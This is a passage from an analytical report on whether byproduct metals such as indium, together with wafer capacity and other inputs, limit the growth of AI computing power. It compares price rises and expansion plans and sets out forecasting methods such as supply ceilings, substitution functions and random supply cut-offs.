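Wafer makers' purchases explain little of this. Suppose indium supply has an elasticity of 0.10, as Fu estimated, and demand has an elasticity of −0.10. If buyers want a fraction d more indium at the old price, the price multiplies by

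k = (1 + d)^(1 / (0.10 + 0.10)) = (1 + d)⁵

By the widely repeated estimate, demand for indium phosphide wafers rose by at most 1 million 2-inch equivalents in 2026. Even without recycling, making that many wafers takes about 11 tonnes of indium, or 1% of world output, which would raise the price of indium by about 5%. If all indium users decided to hold one extra month of stock and bought it within a year, demand would rise by 8% and the price by about 49%. These price estimates depend on uncertain elasticities, but stockpiling could clearly explain most of the actual price rise, and the extra wafer demand could not.

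Buyers had reasons to stockpile indium. According to Crangle, China exported 72% less unwrought indium in September 2025 than a year earlier, while its output was flat. China has required export licences for indium phosphide since February 2025, but not for indium metal. Even so, Reuters' *China tightens indium export checks as AI demand increases* (2026) reported that a European buyer had to tell customs about its end users for the first time, and that a North American buyer waited several days for approvals that once took less than a day. Reuters did not identify any blocked shipments.

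Export restrictions alone can't explain why the price also rose inside China, because keeping metal in the country should make indium cheaper there. iFeng attributes the rise to demand for screen coatings as well as wafers, and quotes a securities firm that blames environmental rules for falling Chinese output. Traders may also have pushed the price up. Between 2011 and 2014 a Chinese exchange called Fanya accumulated indium, and the price rose from about 4,180 to 7,140 yuan a kilogram. That peak was well above the 2026 price, and it came long before AI companies needed large numbers of lasers. The price fell to 1,800 yuan after the exchange collapsed in 2015.

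### Tungsten and tantalum rose more than indium

If byproduct status caused the price rises of 2026, byproducts should have risen more than metals that companies mine for themselves. They did not.

| Metal | Mostly a byproduct? | Price rise | Period | Reported supply problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | No | Three- to fourfold at the peak | Up to late 2026 | China exporting less raw material |
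| Tantalum | No | 158% | End of 2025 to 1 June 2026 | Landslides at a Congolese mine |
| Indium | Yes | About 60% | January to mid-June 2026 | Falling exports from China |
| Tin | No | 50%, later 33% | November 2025 to June 2026 | Limits on mining in Myanmar, Indonesia and Congo |
| Germanium | Uncertain | Almost a third, in Europe | June and July 2025 | Chinese export licences |

The tungsten figure is the increase in raw material costs that the Shenzhen drill maker Jinzhou described, so it is less reliable than a market price. *Importing raw materials, exporting value* (Cao, 2026) describes a shift in China's tungsten industry away from being a major exporter of raw materials. The germanium figure comes from Argus' *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025) and covers an earlier period than the others, so it is only loosely comparable. CCTV Finance reported that one Chinese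 producer's sales of germanium for optical fibre rose more than 95% in the first three quarters of 2026, which suggests demand has stayed strong.

The figures for the other three metals come from iFeng. TrendForce's *"Compute Metals" Skyrocket in Price* (2026) and Global Times' *AI boom turns copper, aluminum and niche metals into 'compute metals'* (2026) give nearly the same percentages for the first half of the year. iFeng published its figures on 16 June, before the half-year ended, so the three reports are probably not independent.

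An ordinary mining accident can have a larger effect than byproduct status, as it did with tantalum. The Rubaya area in eastern Congo supplies about 15% of the world's tantalum. Landslides stopped work there in January and struck again in March. The price of tantalum ore rose from $80 to $257.50 a pound. AI added to demand at the same time, because an AI server uses more than ten times as many tantalum capacitors as an ordinary one.

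AI-related uses take only 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes of tin, or 3% to 4% of the roughly 370,000 tonnes the world will use in 2026. iFeng says nearly all the growth in demand comes from AI, but mine output was also failing to grow in all four of the main producing regions it lists. The price of tin fell by more than 8% in one week in June after the chip company Broadcom's forecast disappointed investors, which suggests that these markets respond to expectations about AI as well as to actual use.

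Products that contain little or no byproduct metal also became more expensive. Murata, the largest maker of ceramic capacitors, planned to raise the prices of its capacitors for AI servers by 10% to 40% from July, according to *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026). Suppliers of power chips and circuit-board materials gained bargaining power with their customers. A sudden rise in orders and a limited number of qualified factories explain both these increases and the rise in wafer prices.

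Indium's status as a byproduct may still affect how long high prices last, but a few months of prices are too few to tell. Indium's price stayed high for years after 2005, but refiners in 2026 have more unused capacity than wafer makers are likely to need.

### New wafer capacity and long-term contracts

Wafer makers have responded to the shortage with large expansions.

| Company | Plan | Date |
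|---|---|---|
| AXT | Double capacity, then double it again | August 2026, then 2027 |
| Yunnan Germanium | Add 300,000 wafers a year (4-inch equivalents), for a total of 450,000 | About October 2027 |
| Sumitomo Electric | Three times its fiscal 2024 output | Fiscal 2028 |
| Vital Materials | Add 3 million wafers a year | 2029 |
| JX Advanced Metals | Seven to ten times its capacity, for up to $755 million | No date given |

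Yunnan Germanium's new line is expected to cost only about 189 million yuan ($28 million) and would add about 1.2 million 2-inch equivalents a year, more than the 750,000 that the whole industry could supposedly supply in 2026. But ending the shortage takes more than money and furnaces. Global Semi Research points out that Chinese suppliers have plenty of crystal furnaces and that controlling the growth process is harder. Guanyan expects expansions to take 18 to 36 months, plus 8 to 12 more to raise yields, and expects supply to stay tight until 2028.

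Larger wafers would help ease the shortage because a 6-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 4-inch one, but larger crystals are harder to grow without defects. Coherent already makes lasers on 6-inch wafers, while AXT's 6-inch lines are only now moving into pilot production. Yole estimates that manufacturers will still make 80% of lasers on smaller wafers in 2026.

Laser makers are paying in advance to reserve wafers. In July 2026 Lumentum signed a contract with AXT that runs through 2031 and includes two deposits of $43.5 million each. Coherent made a similar agreement, although reports of the amount differ. *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* (Wang, 2026) gives $22.3 million. *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* (Semiconductor Today) gives $25.4 million and attributes the $22.3 million to the Chinese company Casella. AXT's order backlog grew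 from over $100 million to more than $500 million in one quarter.

Indium would make up less than 1% of the value of the largest reported order for indium phosphide wafers. According to CCTV Finance, a Chinese company expects to sell at least $601 million of 6-inch wafers between 2027 and 2029 to a photonics company with plants in Switzerland and Sweden. At $4,000 each, that is about 150,000 wafers, which would contain less than 7 tonnes of indium, worth about $4.5 million.

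Nvidia has invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, according to *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026). This supports the view that AI companies can pay for what they need, but money spent on factories in 2026 produces few lasers that year. *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reports that suppliers still described a severe shortage in August, even after China had relaxed some controls on wafer exports.

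### Ways to use fewer indium phosphide lasers

Silicon photonics, which transceiver makers already use, needs fewer laser chips. In a conventional transceiver, each lane has its own laser with a built-in modulator that turns data into pulses of light, so an 800-gigabit module needs four to eight indium phosphide chips. In silicon photonics, a silicon chip makes the pulses, and one steady laser can supply several lanes.

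Having each laser supply more lanes may save few wafers, because the laser has to be more powerful and therefore larger. Global Semi Research estimates that a 3-inch wafer yields just over 200 lasers of 400 milliwatts, but several times as many of 70 milliwatts. If a wafer yielded 1,000 small lasers that each supplied two lanes, or 200 large ones that each supplied eight, it would support 2,000 lanes with the small lasers and 1,600 with the large ones.

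Gallium arsenide lasers are in good supply, but they emit light at about 850 nanometres, and Yole's analysts say they can't serve AI links longer than about 100 metres. Switching to them would also replace dependence on indium with dependence on gallium, nearly all of which comes from China.

Continuing to use copper links inside racks would save the most indium phosphide. Yole expects links inside racks to account for 74% of sales of laser chips and related parts for AI in 2031, or about $22 billion, compared with almost nothing today. Its forecast for the whole market fell from $43.5 billion in the October article to about $30 billion in December, so the pace of the shift away from copper is very uncertain. If copper lasts a few years longer than Yole expects, wafer makers will have more time to catch up, but rack designers will have to keep chips within a few metres of each other and accept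 the extra power that fast copper links use.

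## How a compute forecast could include materials

A forecaster can leave a metal out, cap its supply, treat it as an input that other inputs can partly replace, or treat a supply cut-off as a random event that delays construction. These approaches differ mainly in their assumptions about what buyers do when the metal runs short.

### Leaving metals out

A compute forecast that leaves out a metal assumes that producers will always supply enough of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, concludes that neither energy nor chip production is likely to stop training compute from growing at current rates before 2030. It projects enough electricity for training runs of about 10 gigawatts, and enough chips for a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, ten times what the current trend requires. Neither estimate includes metal supply.

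Some forecasts count minerals only as an environmental impact. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) projected the footprint of AI video generation to 2030. Their measure of mineral depletion rises about 45-fold in the main scenario because it follows the number of GPUs, but they say the model does not represent supply constraints.

### A ceiling for each metal

A forecast could treat a metal's supply as a ceiling on computing power by assuming that each unit of computing power needs a fixed amount of the metal. The forecast would then be the lowest ceiling among all its inputs, the method used in Epoch AI's 2024 report.

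A course calculator at Stanford applies the same rule to growth rates. By default, chip production grows by 45% a year, memory bandwidth by 28%, energy capacity by 15% and network bandwidth by 35%. Computing power therefore grows by 15%, the lowest of these rates, while demand grows by 310%. The course page calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and notes that real inputs depend on one another and that several can be scarce at once.

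The growth rate of a metal's output is a poor guide to whether the metal will limit AI computing power. Indium output has grown by about 3.8% a year since 2014, so adding it to the calculator would cut the forecast growth of computing power to 3.8% a year, even though AI uses only a few per cent of the world's indium. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by about 150% a year since 2024, far above the calculator's 15%. Computing power can grow faster than its inputs because AI companies can take a larger share of an input from other users and newer chips do more work per watt.

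Comparing growth rates works better when AI already uses nearly all of each input. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips grows 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower of the two eventually limits how fast the world's capacity to run AI models can grow. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year.

For a metal, the ceiling has to be an amount:

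ceiling = A × Q / m

A metal's supply limits the computing power that can be built each year to Q × A / m, where Q is the metal's yearly supply, A is the largest share of it that AI companies could win from other users, and m is the amount of metal that each unit of computing power needs. If AI companies could win half of 2025 indium output, they would have 550 tonnes. Making all the indium phosphide wafers in the high 2026 demand forecast would take 13 to 60 tonnes, so the ceiling is 9 to 42 times that demand.

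### An input that others can partly replace

Manufacturers can use less of a metal by redesigning a product or spending more on other parts. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [θ × M^ρ + (1 − θ) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is output, M is the amount of metal and K is the amount of everything else, each measured relative to a starting value of 1. θ is the metal's initial share of cost. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs can replace the metal. If σ is 0.5 and the metal becomes 10% more expensive relative to the other inputs, manufacturers use about 5% less of it per unit of those inputs. As σ approaches 0, the ratio of metal to other inputs becomes fixed and the formula gives the same answer as a ceiling.

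The table assumes that the metal makes up 0.01% of cost. In the second and third columns, the metal supply halves while other inputs stay the same. The last column shows how far output could grow if the metal supply never increased but the other inputs were unlimited.

| σ | Loss of output when metal halves | Rise in the metal's relative price | Greatest possible growth on a fixed metal supply |
|---|---|---|---|
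| 0.5 | 0.01% | 4-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 16-fold | 22-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | About 1,000-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 0.05 | 19% | About 1,000,000-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0 | 50% | No limit | None |

When a metal's cost share is tiny, σ is nearly the same size as the price elasticity of demand. The USGS estimates that elasticity at −0.53 for gallium and −0.245 for germanium, across all users responding to ordinary price changes. Those values would place both metals in the top two rows, where losing half the supply hardly matters. But a laser maker that runs out of wafers this month can substitute almost nothing for them, so its σ is close to 0 at first and rises as engineers find alternatives.

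The price column can be used to check whether the lower rows are realistic. The largest price spikes described earlier were about tenfold. Long before a price rose a thousandfold, other users would sell their metal to AI companies and refiners would process lower-grade material, unless a government prevented the trade.

### A cut-off as a random event

*Artificial Intelligence* treats lost supply as the main danger. It cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers cause large losses for their customers, especially when the input is specialised and hard to replace. Carmakers had a similar experience in 2021, when a shortage of chips priced at a few dollars each cost them an estimated $210 billion, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

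In this kind of forecast, each year has some probability of a cut-off, which removes a fraction L of that year's chips. If sales of computing power normally grow by a factor g each year, the loss sets them back by

delay = ln(1 / (1 − L)) / ln(g)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cut-off removes 30% of one year's chips while output grows 2.5-fold a year. The delay is ln(1 / 0.7) / ln(2.5) = 0.39 years, so sales that year only reach the level the trend had reached about 4.7 months earlier.

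If growth resumes from the lower level after the setback, sales stay 4.7 months behind the old trend. If factories return to that trend the following year, the total stock of chips recovers quickly, because each year's production is larger than all previous production combined. Assuming older chips stay in use, the stock is about 2.6 months behind at the end of the bad year and one month behind a year later.

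If the chance of such a cut-off were 5% a year (also an invented figure), the average delay would be only about a week for each year of the forecast, but the chance of at least one cut-off within five years would be 23%. This method therefore hardly changes the central forecast and mostly adds a tail of bad outcomes.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows the probabilities of supply disruptions well. The USGS has estimated some of them, such as about 4% for a halt in South African ruthenium supplies, but export bans are harder to estimate because they depend on political decisions with few precedents.

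### When a metal deserves a place

A forecaster can screen metals by estimating when AI's demand would reach the largest share of supply it could win:

t = ln(A / s) / ln(g)

This formula replaces the 100% in the earlier exhaustion formula with A, the share of supply that AI companies could win. A is below 100% because some other users have long contracts or can pay almost as much. As before, s is AI's present share of supply and g is the yearly growth factor in its use of the metal.

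If s is 2%, A is 50% and g is 1.95, slightly less than doubling each year, then t = ln(25) / ln(1.95), or about 4.8 years. The metal belongs in the forecast if suppliers and users would need longer than that to respond. Intel took four years to go from announcing a new transistor insulator to selling processors that used it. If replacing the metal took as long, work would have to start within about ten months. Chinese refiners have added capacity within two years, but doubling the metal's output would delay the limit by only about one year.

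AI's use of the metal would also have to grow 25-fold before it reached the limit. If the amount of metal per watt stayed the same, companies would then be adding about 375 gigawatts of AI data centres a year, so electricity would almost certainly run short first, as in the earlier calculation.

The next table applies the formula with A at 50% throughout. For indium, g is 1.8, in line with Yole's forecast for wafer sales, and for hafnium and gallium it is 1.95. Advanced logic wafers, the silicon on which chipmakers build processors, are a useful check because they are already in short supply.

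| Input | AI's share of supply | Years until it binds | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indium | 1% to 6% | 3.6 to 6.7 | Idle refineries at once, new ones in under two years |
| Hafnium | Under 0.2% | More than 8 | A new insulator in about four years |
| Gallium | Up to 11% in 2030, all data centres | 2.3 after 2030 | Idle Chinese plants at once, plants elsewhere in six months or more |
| Advanced logic wafers | 12% in 2025 | 1.3 to 2.1 | New factories in two to four years |

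The 12% comes from Epoch AI and covers the four largest designers of AI chips. If their use of wafers grows two- to threefold a year from the middle of 2025, the formula predicts a shortage between late 2026 and the middle of 2027. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, had been running near or above 100% of planned capacity since late 2025, so the formula correctly predicted a shortage but dated it roughly a year too late.

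One reason is that the 12% covers all lines from 3 to 5 nanometres, while demand was moving to the 3-nanometre lines alone. The share AI could win was also probably below 50%, since TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when they pay less. Both problems would affect metals too. AI's share of high-purity gallium is larger than its share of all gallium, and contracts or export licences can make A much smaller than it would be under bidding alone.

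### What limits compute in late 2026

The tightest constraint on AI computing power has changed several times in three years. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging was the main limit on chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which it expects to stay scarce through 2027. CNAS looked at data centres as well as chips and considered power the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. By May 2026, CNAS ranked logic wafers and memory as the tightest constraints, with packaging easing.

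| Constraint | AI's share of supply in 2025 | State in 2026 | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | Severe shortage | Several years for new factories |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 12% | Severe shortage | Two to four years |
| Advanced packaging | Over 90% | Short, but less so than in 2024 | No figure |
| Power | No figure | Main limit for some companies | About five years' wait for a US grid connection |
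| Indium phosphide wafers | No figure | Short, with AXT rationing customers | 18 to 36 months, then 8 to 12 to raise yields |
| Indium, gallium, germanium | Probably a few per cent or less | Expensive outside China, no known loss of AI hardware | Months to a few years |

The order of the first four is uncertain. Packaging was still a problem, as a shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that packaging and the most advanced production lines were still in short supply.

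Power and chips also affect each other. A company that expects to lack electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. But *TSMC sees no sign of slowing semiconductor demand* (Park, 2026) reports that TSMC told investors in October that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked customers' finances and access to power. In April its chief executive had suggested that supply could meet demand in 2027, but the company now expects supply to be tighter that year.

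AI companies got more logic wafers and memory by outbidding phone and computer makers, until they began to run up against the industry's total capacity. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and CNAS notes that long contracts make some capacity unavailable at any price. AI companies are far from this limit with indium and gallium, because other users still buy most of both metals.

### Longer lead times

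Epoch AI has argued that the growth of compute will slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unsure of the returns, so they are likely to expand in steps of about tenfold and wait for the results of each step before paying for the next.

| Investment by one AI company | What it needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
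| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI adjusted the date to around 2035 because the delays accumulate from one step to the next.

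The argument concerns a company's total compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years if companies devoted more of their chips to them. It also noted that the effect could be smaller if companies build faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, or if governments pay for large projects in advance.

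Compute spending shows little sign of the slowdown so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. But the trillion-dollar step has not happened yet, so these estimates do not refute the argument.

Materials are missing from the list of lead times, but byproduct metals might not make a project take longer. A two-year refinery expansion can be finished during the four or five years it takes to build a chip factory, so the metal delays the project only if nobody orders it in time. Main metals can take longer. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of AI, says that a major copper mine takes 15 to 20 years from discovery to production.

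### Forecasts from 2026 that include materials

*Photons = Tokens* argues that AI could create real scarcity of materials, because substitution needs time, money and a physical alternative. It estimates that AI data centres need 27 to 66 tons of copper per megawatt. At that rate, the roughly 15 gigawatts added in 2025 would have used 2% to 4% of the world's copper that year. By the binding-date test, AI's copper use would reach half of current world output in about four to five years, long before a new mine could open, although limits on electricity would again stop the growth sooner.

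The copper figures of 27 to 66 tons per megawatt may be too high. According to The Oregon Group, the IEA projects that all data centres will need 512,000 tonnes of copper for the capacity they add in 2030. At 27 to 66 tons per megawatt, that would equip only 8 to 19 gigawatts, about as much as AI companies alone added in 2025. Either the IEA expected much slower growth than has happened, or it assumed that data centres use much less copper per megawatt.

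Other studies start from a construction scenario and assess which materials might run short. Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* assumes that data centre capacity doubles to 240 gigawatts by 2030 and rates each raw material by supply risk and importance. The Payne Institute's 2026 model of 20 materials estimates demand per component. Government agencies usually start from the minerals instead. Export Finance Australia's *World—Rapid critical minerals demand meets incremental supply* treats AI as a source of demand alongside electric vehicles and power grids.

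These studies can show which materials deserve attention, but they estimate demand, not how much computing power a given supply of metal would allow. Epoch AI's April 2026 report on robot production comes closer to that kind of estimate. It uses the supply of upstream components and the time needed to build factories to estimate how many robots the world could make.

### Whether the extra detail is worth it

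The main argument for adding metals is that a forecast based on today's shortages will miss the next one. Packaging, power, memory and logic wafers have each been the leading constraint at some point within about three years. Epoch AI's component data covers only the chip, not the networking equipment that contains much of the indium and germanium. *Artificial Intelligence* cites evidence that measures of companies' exposure to foreign disruptions are too low because they leave out suppliers' suppliers.

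Prices also suggest that these markets are under strain. The IEA reports that prices of strategic minor minerals more than doubled during the rally that began in 2024, and that the price of tungsten rose sixfold. A forecast that leaves out metals cannot account for these increases, although high prices do not prove that metal will limit AI.

The main argument against including materials in a compute forecast is that the input data are too poor. If AI's share of indium could be from 1% to 6%, the binding date could vary by 2.7 years at g = 1.95, more than half of the 4.8 years in the example. Nobody has published a usable share for germanium or ruthenium. The power ceiling in Epoch AI's 2024 report already spanned a factor of 100, so a rough estimate for a metal would add little precision.

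Adding many uncertain ceilings also biases a forecast downwards, because another ceiling can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose a forecaster adds ten metals that don't actually limit growth, and each has a 3% chance of being underestimated by enough to become the lowest ceiling. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one metal wrongly sets the forecast is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

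Forecasters can avoid much of this error by modelling components instead of elements. A ceiling on the supply of indium phosphide wafers would account for furnaces, yields, export licences and indium, and wafer makers publish sales and expansion plans that refiners do not. That ceiling would not account for a sudden halt in exports of a metal that several components need, such as gallium. Forecasters could better model such a halt as a random event.
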